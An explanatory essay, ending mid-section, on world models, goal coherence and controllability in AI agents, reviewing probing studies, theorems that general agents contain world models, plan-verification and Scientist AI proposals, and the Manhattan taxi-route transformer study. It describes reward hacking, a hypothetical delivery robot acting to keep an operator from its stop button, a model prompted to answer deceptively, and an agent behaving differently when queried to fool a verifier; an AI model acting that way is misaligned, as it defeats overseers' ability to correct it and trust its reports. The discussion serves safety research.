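# World models, goals and control in capable AI agents: what the experiments show

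## World models, goals, consistency and control: the ideas needed

An AI agent is a computer system that acts, observes the results and uses them to choose its next action. Some agents operate machines, and many now write and run code or use a web browser for a user. People who build or regulate agents want to know whether an agent has an accurate picture of its surroundings, whether it pursues its objective steadily, and whether anyone can correct or stop it. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

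A robot that delivers parcels across a town can have an excellent map but the wrong objective. If its builders score it by the number of parcels it scans as delivered, it may learn to leave them all on the nearest doorstep. Another robot may have the right objective but a map that predates the closure of a bridge, so it keeps driving to the barrier and getting stuck. We can't infer from the quality of a robot's map or objective whether it will halt when an operator presses the stop button. A robot with a good map and the right objective may keep driving because nothing in its training connected the button with halting, while one with a bad map may halt at once. Controllability, meaning how far people can understand, redirect, correct or stop an agent, therefore needs its own tests.

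All this concerns only what is possible. It is a harder, empirical question whether training that improves one of these properties tends to improve or damage another.

### How an agent comes to act as it does

The standard vocabulary comes from control engineering and machine learning, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets it out in a form that fits the robot well. The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, how much charge it has and which gates are shut. The robot rarely has access to the whole state, so it works from current and past observations, such as camera images. An action is anything it can do next, such as turning left or waiting. The policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. Programmers may write this rule, or a neural network may learn it. The state changes after each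 action, and because streets are unpredictable, the change is described with probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the robot takes action a in state s.

Reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps of reward that training counts when it adjusts an action. Suppose a proper delivery earns 10 points, each minute of waiting loses 1 point, and dumping the parcel at a locked gate earns 2. If the gate opens after four minutes and the delivery happens in the fifth, waiting earns 6 points in all. Training with a five-minute horizon therefore favours waiting, while training with a one-minute horizon favours dumping, since 2 is more than −1. The horizon is a property of the training process, and a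 policy trained with a short horizon may still contain a good deal of information about what happens later.

The robot that leaves every parcel on the nearest doorstep is reward hacking, which means it earns high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The training procedure worked correctly, but the score it used measured the wrong thing.

Many current agents are software without a robot body. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls external tools and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. The robot's dispatcher might be such an agent, with text messages as observations and commands as actions. Language models often write intermediate text, called the chain of thought,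 while working towards an answer or action. This text gives observers a kind of access to the model that a bare steering policy does not. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect what it does from its chain of thought and its actions. This depends on how closely the chain of thought follows the computation behind the action.

### Weak and strong senses of "world model"

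In the full sense, a world model is information inside an agent about the state of its surroundings and how they change when it acts. Researchers use the term much more loosely. As Zhu observes, it now covers video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and some people would say that an action policy implicitly contains a world model.

In the weak sense, a network has a world model if someone can read the current state of its surroundings from its internal activity. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes this precise using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera observes a living room, and a network turns the images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, converts its internal activity into the robot's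 position on a floor plan. It does not have to be able to simulate the results of actions. Testing for a world model requires examining the internal activity, because a system could perform well without one. For example, a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table.

In the strong sense, a world model also includes prediction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, whose error stays below some fixed bound. A delivery robot with such a model has the information needed to compare turning left with turning right before doing either. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes estimating the present state from predicting the next one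 given an action. A robot could register exactly where it is and which gates are shut, yet have no information about what would happen if it pushed one.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually look for a world model in the weak sense with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. To build one for the robot, an engineer drives the robot to a few thousand known positions, records the activity of one layer of its network at each (a long list of numbers), and fits a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the position. If the same weighted sum works at positions the engineer left out of the fitting, the activity carries information about position.

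A successful probe doesn't show that the robot uses the map to steer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that the probe may have picked up a correlate of the property instead. If the robot drives the same route every day, for example, a probe for position might be detecting the time. The information may also have been available in the input already, which is why Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract it from the raw data. Even a genuine, learned map may go unused. Li and colleagues describe a possible case in which the network's internal activity is divided into two parts, with the map in one, and the rest of the network reads only the other, so a probe would find the map even though it has no effect on what the robot does.

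Something similar happens in real networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks encode grammatical properties their task does not need. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials in which a model had answered wrongly. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer in 74 per cent of these trials, 37 times the chance rate.

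Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they edit the internal activity and check whether behaviour changes to match. Li and colleagues recount an early example from Alec Radford's group, which had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked the writer's mood. The network wrote negative text when the group fixed the unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. To test the delivery robot in the same way, researchers would edit its internal activity so that the probe reads a position one street further east, then check whether the robot turns as it would if it were really there.

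*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the parts of a model's activity that a probe reads also drive the model's answers. The team instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to judge factual statements deceptively, and used an existing probe for truth. They removed groups of components using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites internal activity as a sum of a few components out of thousands. Removing components that weighed heavily in the probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the True/False answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the team ranked the components on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12 per cent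 flipped for components that mattered to both and 8.5 per cent for those that mattered only to the probe. The probe's own components therefore have some effect, but they are a poor guide to which parts of the activity drive the answer.

A probe's failure is also weak evidence, because a network may use information that the probe didn't find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. Probes recovered hardly any information about the count from some pieces of middle-layer activity, yet swapping those pieces changed the network's answer.

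### Does intelligent action need an internal model?

Engineers argued over world models long before anyone could look for them in trained networks. The early mobile robots Shakey, at the research institute SRI, and the Cart, at Stanford, sensed their surroundings, built a model of them and planned a path in that model before moving. They were extremely slow, and most of the computing time went into perception and model-building. The Cart also lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) concluded that "the world is its own best model" and that a robot should keep consulting its sensors instead of building a model.

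His laboratory built robots that worked this way. Herbert, which collected soda cans, kept no information for longer than three seconds, and the modules that produced its behaviour sent one another no messages. When the laser finder had lined the robot up with a can, it did not signal the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as "going south through a doorway, turn left", with one set for an empty hand and another for a full one. It did not plan paths or build maps, although observers thought it did.

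Brooks denied that competent action needs a complete, central model of the surroundings. Some critics thought he was forbidding representation altogether, but he rejected that reading and allowed partial models fitted to a task. Another of his laboratory's robots, Toto, built a map of landmarks and used it to navigate. Brooks expected his approach to extend eventually to human intelligence, and called that an empirical question.

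The opposing view is older. The psychologist Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. An engineer with such a model need not build a bridge and send a train over it to learn whether it holds. Craik's hypothesis was about why models are useful. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that models are necessary. They considered regulators, which are devices or organisms that keep outcomes steady as a thermostat does, and measured success by how little the outcomes vary. They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state of the system with the same action, and they called that mapping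 from states to actions a model. Richens and colleagues object that the mapping could be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens would qualify. That seems right, and it means the theorem supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title. Richens and colleagues offer a different proof, for agents that can reach many different goals.

Whether an agent needs a map seems to depend mainly on the range of goals it must reach. Herbert had one job, and its homing rules worked because somebody who knew about doorways and turnings had chosen them, so its policy contained knowledge of the building even though the robot held no map. It is much less clear what could replace a map for a robot that must reach a new address by a route that has changed since yesterday. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that navigation agents can form something like a map during training, so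 an agent that wasn't designed with a map may still have one.

### Coherence of maps, preferences and errors

"Coherent" has at least three meanings in this field, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Map coherence concerns whether an agent's picture of the world is one consistent structure or a set of conflicting fragments. The robot's network might place Mill Street north of the canal on trips from the depot and south of it on trips from the station. Each fragment works well for its own routes, so the conflict appears only when a detour requires both.

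Preference coherence concerns whether an agent's choices between outcomes fit a single consistent ranking. Saying that a robot "prefers" one outcome to another means here only that it reliably brings about the first when it could bring about either. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C always prefers A to C. A robot that delivers medicine before flowers, flowers before letters, and letters before medicine breaks this rule, so no ranking of the three fits its choices. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose the robot prefers medicine at noon to medicine at one o'clock, but has no preference between flowers at noon and the medicine at either hour. This can't be indifference, because if the robot ranked the flowers exactly equal to the later medicine, it would have to prefer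 the earlier medicine to the flowers. Its ranking therefore has a gap, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may have such gaps.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. For a finite list of certain outcomes, one exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive; choices between gambles require further conditions. A utility function summarises an agent's choices, whereas reward is a signal that designers use in training, and the two may differ. An observer also can't tell from a utility function whether the agent's map is true. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a policy that picks its actions at random. An agent with consistent preferences may also make little effort to satisfy them. Goal-directedness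 is the degree to which an agent uses the abilities it has to bring about a particular outcome. A robot that can open gates but sits in front of closed ones has low goal-directedness, even if it ranks its parcels consistently.

Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a constant mistake. Suppose the robot makes the same delivery four times, and we measure how many metres past the door it stops. Results of 3, 3, 3 and 3 give an average squared error of 9, all of it constant, so the incoherence is zero. Results of 3, −3, 3 and −3 also give 9, but all of it comes from variation, so the incoherence is one. Results of 1, 5, 1 and 5 give an average squared error of 13, of which 9 comes from the constant overshoot and 4 from variation, so the incoherence is about 0.31. Low incoherence does not imply accuracy, since a robot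 that stops 3 metres past the door every time has an incoherence of zero.

### Consistency and control

The safety question is whether the consistency that makes an agent effective also makes it harder to redirect, or easier to inspect. To see why it might be harder to redirect, suppose the robot ranks outcomes by the number of parcels delivered, and its world model includes the stop button and the operator walking towards it. Being stopped means fewer deliveries, so the robot ranks an action that keeps the operator away above one that does not, even though nobody made resisting part of its objective. A robot that could not predict how its actions would affect the operator would find such an action only by trial and error.

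An accurate world model can also help people control an agent. Richens and colleagues note that several safety proposals need a predictive model of the agent and its surroundings to check a plan before the agent acts on it, and a capable agent might itself be the source of that model. A world model also helps to identify the agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model of the agent's surroundings to infer from its behaviour the reward that the behaviour serves, though it can determine that reward fully only with behaviour from several environments. It works best when the agent's choices are consistent. If a robot makes thirty deliveries to the same wrong door, an engineer can learn much more about its objective than if it delivers to thirty different wrong doors. However, knowing the objective does not by itself give the engineer a way to change it.

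## A proof that general agents must contain a world model

Brooks's robot Herbert had a single task, collecting cans, and did it without a map, and the good regulator theorem does not show that it needed one. But Richens and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, prove that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain a world model in the strong sense, whatever the agent's architecture or training. They show that anyone who can query the policy can calculate from the agent's choices, to within a known error, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

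### The setting and the main theorem

The proof assumes a simplified world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent always observes the complete state. Its policy is deterministic, so it always chooses the same action given the same goal and the same history.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal specifies states to reach or actions to take, and whether the agent must do so now, at the next step or eventually. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

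The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent in the same world. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 achieves it at least 48 per cent of the time. Theorem 1 assumes that the same δ holds for every goal up to depth n.

Let P be the true probability of some transition, and P̂ the value that someone calculates from the policy. Theorem 1 states that

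|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.04, the error is at most about 0.36 at depth 5, 0.10 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. The bound at depth 5 is nearly useless. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet its bound at depth 500 is 0.10, the same as the first agent's at depth 50.

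The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P = 0.01 and δ = 0.04, the error at depth 50 can be as large as 0.02, which is twice the probability. A delivery robot could meet the theorem's conditions at that depth even if its policy treated a bridge that fails once in a hundred crossings as perfectly safe. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that agents that have limited depth or sometimes fail need to learn only the more common transitions.

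### How either-or goals reveal a probability

The proof is a procedure for getting the probabilities out. Suppose an engineer wants to recover, from the robot's policy alone, the probability that pushing a certain gate opens it. The true value is 0.3. The engineer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left now, then push the gate ten times in all, with the gate opening at most k times;
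- turn right now, then push the gate ten times in all, with the gate opening more than k times.

After each push, the robot returns to the closed gate and tries again, which it can always do because every state is reachable. The two alternatives require different first actions, so the robot cannot pursue both, and the engineer can tell which one it is pursuing from its first turn alone.

The engineer then repeats the query with different values of k. The best possible agent always picks the likelier alternative:

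| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The robot switches from right to left at k = 3, the median number of openings in ten pushes. The procedure subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes to get an estimate of 0.25. With a hundred pushes, the switch would come at k = 30 and the estimate would be 0.295. Each push adds two sub-goals (being at the gate and pushing it, then the result), and the first turn adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21 and a hundred make one of depth 201. Competence at deeper goals therefore yields a more accurate model.

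An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but it can pursue the less likely alternative only if that alternative's chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. With δ = 0.04 the robot must still switch at k = 3, but with δ = 0.5 it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 0.15 to 0.35. To recover the whole model, the engineer repeats the procedure for every combination of starting state, action and resulting state.

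These goals are peculiar. If a robot reliably picks the likelier alternative for every k, each choice gives information about the probability, so it is not very surprising that one can work out the probability from its choices. How interesting the theorem is depends on how natural it is to expect a general agent to handle such goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that many other sets of simple tasks would also suffice, which seems plausible, but they do not prove it for the kinds of task that people usually give agents.

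### Agents that care only about the next state

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Theorem 2 shows why, at least for myopic agents, whose every goal is to be in one of some set of states immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its policy implies no bound on any individual transition probability.

Suppose the robot wants the gate open at the next step and can push it or ring for the caretaker. It needs to know only which action is more likely to work. It will push whether the chances of success are 90% for pushing and 80% for ringing, or 20% and 10%. The proof extends this to a world where all actions have exactly the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, and the shared probability of reaching a given state can be anything from 0 to 1.

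Theorem 2 shows that myopic agents don't need a world model, and that nobody could recover one from their choices. A myopic agent might still have a detailed model that a probe would find. "Myopic" here does not refer to training with a short optimisation horizon, as in MONA, a method that a later section covers.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained each agent on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience under random actions, with ten agents at each amount. They then queried the agents with a simpler kind of goal, a choice between a run of successful transitions and a run of failed ones.

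Every agent the team tested failed completely on some goals at every depth, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about it. The procedure for recovering a world model still worked. For each agent, the team found the greatest depth at which the average failure rate was at most 0.04. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate at which the bound in Theorem 1 shrinks.

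For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 when the queries went to depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, it was 0.171 and 0.155. Deeper queries hardly helped in that case because accuracy was limited by what the agents had learned. Even the 0.031 error is about what limited experience alone would produce. Ten thousand steps give around 100 observations of each combination of state and action, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

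However, each of these agents built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan its actions, although the extraction procedure used only the actions the agent chose. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't test the more striking claim that an agent without an explicit model must have learned one implicitly, so that claim rests on the proof.

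### Randomised policies and hidden states

Many real agents choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases, though with some drawbacks.

With a randomised policy, the engineer compares the probabilities of the first turns and finds where the more probable one changes. This works only if δ is below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin for every either-or goal and then carries out its choice perfectly succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser than in Theorem 1. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, it is about 0.19 near depth 50 and 0.04 near depth 500, compared with 0.10 and 0.03 in Theorem 1.

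Surprisingly, the extension to partial observation holds even for an agent that can't see anything. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so a blindfolded robot can wander at random until it has pushed the gate ten times. Its only real decision is the first turn. It needs the probability to get that right, but it never needs to know where it is or whether it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If every state looks the same and the goals mention only what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

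*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a weaker but more useful conclusion about hidden states. Different hidden worlds can produce identical observations, so good performance need not reveal the transition probabilities. But for an agent to perform well, its memory must distinguish two histories if they lead to different predictions about what it will observe and its tasks depend on the difference. For example, a delivery robot at an unmarked crossroads may see the same thing whether it came from the depot or the station, but it has to remember where it came from if its next turn depends on that. This is probably the more relevant result for agents that work from camera images or web pages.

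Nayebi also assumes a limit on the agent's average failure rate over the test goals, instead of a limit that holds for every goal. This fits real agents better and partly explains why the experiment by Richens and colleagues succeeded. However, using deeper goals can reduce the error bound only so far, because part of the bound depends only on the average failure rate and is always larger than it. An average failure rate of 0.04 therefore leaves a possible error of more than 0.04 at any depth.

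Cifuentes's third result makes the goals much simpler. The original proof uses goals with an enormous number of alternative sequences, one for every order in which the successes and failures could occur. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time. The gate with P = 0.3, for example, has a 0.30 chance of opening on one push, a 0.34 chance of staying shut for three pushes in a row, and a 0.24 chance of staying shut for four. The best possible agent therefore chooses three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. Those two choices show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. This weakens the complaint that the theorem relies on peculiar goals, though a choice between one success and four failures is still unusual.

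### Causal models and the good regulator theorem

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), two members of the same team, Richens and Everitt, proved a theorem about agents whose environment changes. They describe the environment as a set of variables that influence one another. The agent observes some of them and makes a decision. Someone intervenes, for instance by fixing one variable at a new value, and tells the agent what has changed. The theorem states that if the agent still decides well after every such intervention, its policy contains a causal model of which variables influence which and how strongly. If the agent's performance falls slightly short, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

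Richens and Everitt's main example is a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good assessments after any change of this kind, the doctor must know roughly how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. The proof resembles the one with either-or goals. They apply mixtures of interventions, find the points at which the agent's best decision changes, and calculate the causal relations from those points.

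A causal model contains more information than the transition probabilities do. Suppose a red lamp beside the gate is always lit when the gate is locked. The transition probabilities record that the lamp and the lock change together, but not whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp's circuit controls the lock. A robot that pursues new goals in an unchanged town doesn't need to know which is true, but it does need to know if someone removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Nayebi adds that even perfect transition probabilities do not in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

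The 2024 theorem also has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and the theorem does not hold in a few finely tuned environments. More importantly for agents, it covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this last restriction. Judging by its title, the follow-up *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* does so. It is cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026).

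Both theorems fix the weakness in Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which counts even a policy that always takes the same action as a model. Such a policy fails on the either-or goals. At k = 0, a robot that always turned left would be trying to push the gate ten times without opening it once, and would succeed about 3 per cent as often as the best possible agent. Nayebi observes that constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail once goals take several coordinated steps.

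### What follows for real agents

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, because any training that produces one must also teach it how the world works. If that is right, training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, and nobody can guarantee that an agent will achieve long sequences of goals in an environment too complicated or unpredictable to model. This conclusion counts against the strongest reading of Brooks, but it is consistent with what the robot Herbert could do.

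Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, a gigantic table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without simulating anything. To find out whether an agent plans with its model, researchers have to examine its internal workings, as they did with a puzzle-solving network described in a later section.

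Richens and colleagues object that interventions on a network's internal activity may be circular as evidence for a world model. They argue that such tests assume the agent will respond sensibly to an edited state, which it can do only if it already has a causal model. This doesn't seem persuasive to me, since a researcher who edits the robot's recorded position can see whether it turns without assuming that it will. The method Richens and colleagues use does have a practical advantage, because it needs only the agent's choices and would work on a system whose internal activity is secret.

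In Theorem 1, the procedure recovers the true model of the world, because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. An engineer may be more interested in the robot's own model, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. For example, if a robot's map predates the closure of a bridge, the procedure would show that the robot treats the bridge as open. If an agent has a good model but plans badly with it, the procedure may fail where a probe would succeed.

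Current agents do not meet the conditions of Theorem 1, and some cannot. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose each action from the current state and goal alone. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, its failure rate cannot stay below any fixed level less than 1 as goals become deeper without limit. The intuition is that small shortfalls multiply. Suppose an agent succeeds at one step 99 per cent as often as it could. If a goal needs that step 500 times, the agent will complete it less than 1 per cent as often as the best possible agent. With that failure rate, Theorem 1 gives an error bound of about 0.39 at depth 500, slightly worse than the 0.36 that a good agent gets at depth 5. So one can't assume a fixed failure rate and make the model as accurate as one likes by using deeper goals.

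Lu and colleagues expect real agents to know only parts of their worlds well, and to depend heavily on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. They propose certifying individual transitions instead of whole agents. An auditor queries the agent about one transition and checks that its choices are consistent with the true probability. For transitions that pass, the error bound is much tighter than in Theorem 1. In their tests with goals of depth 100, it was 0.67 per cent, against 5.31 per cent. They also built a maze with 625 states and placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. The auditor must already know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, so the method is useful for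 checking what an agent has learned, but not for learning something new from the agent.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that can carry out a set of general instructions across many tasks must have a model of the actions those instructions involve. This model can also be partial. A robot arm that can pick up any uncovered block within reach must be able to predict what happens when it does so, but need not predict what happens when it grasps at a block across the room. The team then used language models as partial models in simulated tabletop tasks. Planning with them required searching through fewer actions and earned more reward than planning with a full world model. The researchers asked the language models for predictions directly, rather than extracting a model from an agent's choices.

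None of these papers extracts a world model from a large agent, and one obstacle is the number of transition probabilities. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 of them. A town with thirty gates, each open or shut, has more than a billion states even without counting the robot's positions, and the number of transitions grows with the square of the number of states. Researchers would also have to list the states, and it is hard to imagine how they would do that for an agent that works on the web. Any practical method would have to recover selected parts of the model or use much coarser states.

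### Checking plans and building predictors without goals

The main safety use Richens and colleagues have in mind is checking plans. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an AI system should come with a world model, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system's behaviour against both. For the delivery robot, the statement might be that the robot must never go onto a bridge that is about to open. The verifier would use the model to calculate the chance that a planned route breaks this rule, and reject the route if the chance were too high.

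A good enough model is hard to get. AI systems already solve prediction problems in areas that people cannot model themselves, and supervisors may understand an agent's environment less well than the agent does. Richens and colleagues note that a model extracted from the agent itself would become more accurate as the agent got better at long sequences of goals, which is also when reward hacking and similar problems become more serious.

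The theorem supports this idea less than it first appears to. Safety checks often concern rare disasters, and the relative error is largest for rare transitions. Errors also accumulate over a plan. If each of twenty steps succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole plan succeeds 36 per cent of the time, but a model that estimates 0.92 for each step predicts 19 per cent. The guarantee is also limited to agents that answer the queries competently. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model under which the same behaviour looks good. An agent that behaved differently when queried than in ordinary use would create a similar problem, because the verifier could no longer use its answers to learn about the model behind its ordinary actions.

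In 2025, Bengio and colleagues made a more radical proposal, which is to build a predictor that is not an agent. They called it Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would pursue no goals in the world. People could use it for scientific research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

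Theorem 1 shows that general agents need world models, but it leaves open whether a world model can exist without an agent. The 2024 work on causal models points to a difficulty, because passive observation is almost never enough to determine which variables influence which. A predictor that never acts would have to infer this from records of other people's experiments or from further assumptions about how the world works.

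The other difficulty is keeping the predictor free of goals. Richens and colleagues point out that anyone with an accurate world model can use it to work out good actions for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. Anyone with a Scientist AI could therefore turn it into a capable agent by adding an objective and a planning program, so the scheme's safety would depend on who has access to the predictor as well as on how its builders train it.

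## A route-finding network and its map of Manhattan

Taxi directions are a convenient test of whether a network has learned a coherent map, because researchers can compare what it has learned with the real street plan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained several networks on routes through Manhattan without giving them a map. They took pick-up and drop-off points from the city's public taxi records and generated the routes by computer, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route is a line of text that gives the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions, followed by a stop marker.

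The networks were all transformers, the type behind most language models, and they learned to predict the next item in the line. One learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another learned from 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which the team randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic. The last learned from 91 million random walks, which wander through the streets before reaching the destination.

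### The 2024 finding

The networks did very well by ordinary standards. They produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of origin and destination pairs that were not in the training data, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, meaning that a street leaves the intersection in that direction. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection from the last layer in more than 90 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network.

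But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test uses two different routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The taxi can continue in the same ways after either route, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The team generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network gave every step at least a 1 per cent chance after the other. The pair failed if any step fell below that threshold. The distinction test uses routes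 that end in different situations and looks for continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network's predictions reflect, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current intersection read by probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
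| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 1% of turns | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The detours in the table are adversarial. At a given share of turns, the team replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, while ensuring that the taxi could still reach its destination. The performance of the two networks trained on shortest routes collapsed when one turn in ten was replaced. The random-walk network performed well until most of its turns were replaced.

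Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from each network's routes. They collected routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and gave them to a program that added a false street only when a route could not continue on real ones. Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map contained streets that ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that headed east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. About a fifth of this network's routes were invalid. To check whether random mistakes could explain the false streets, the team took correct routes and randomly changed a direction in the same proportion of them. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that all the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

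### A bad map or bad use of a good one

Suppose a delivery robot has a perfect map but its estimate of its own position slips one street to the east. It turns right, because the map shows a right turn at the estimated position, and runs into a wall. An engineer reconstructing the map from only the list of turns would have to draw a street through the wall. A robot with a correct position estimate but a map that showed a street there would produce the same list, so the engineer can't tell from the list whether the map or the position estimate was wrong.

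The comparison with randomly corrupted routes is inconclusive because it rules out only randomly scattered errors. A robot that has lost its place makes systematic errors, since each wrong turn would be legal somewhere else.

Vafa and colleagues define recovering the map by a network's outputs. The network must be able to generate all the valid routes and no others. None of their networks could, so their 2024 verdict is correct under this definition. But the definition doesn't distinguish between two faults that need different repairs.

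### The map inside the random-walk network

To tell them apart, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) examined the internal activity of the 2024 random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged a layer's activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a characteristic pattern for each intersection, called its signature, which they could look for in the network's activity or add to it.

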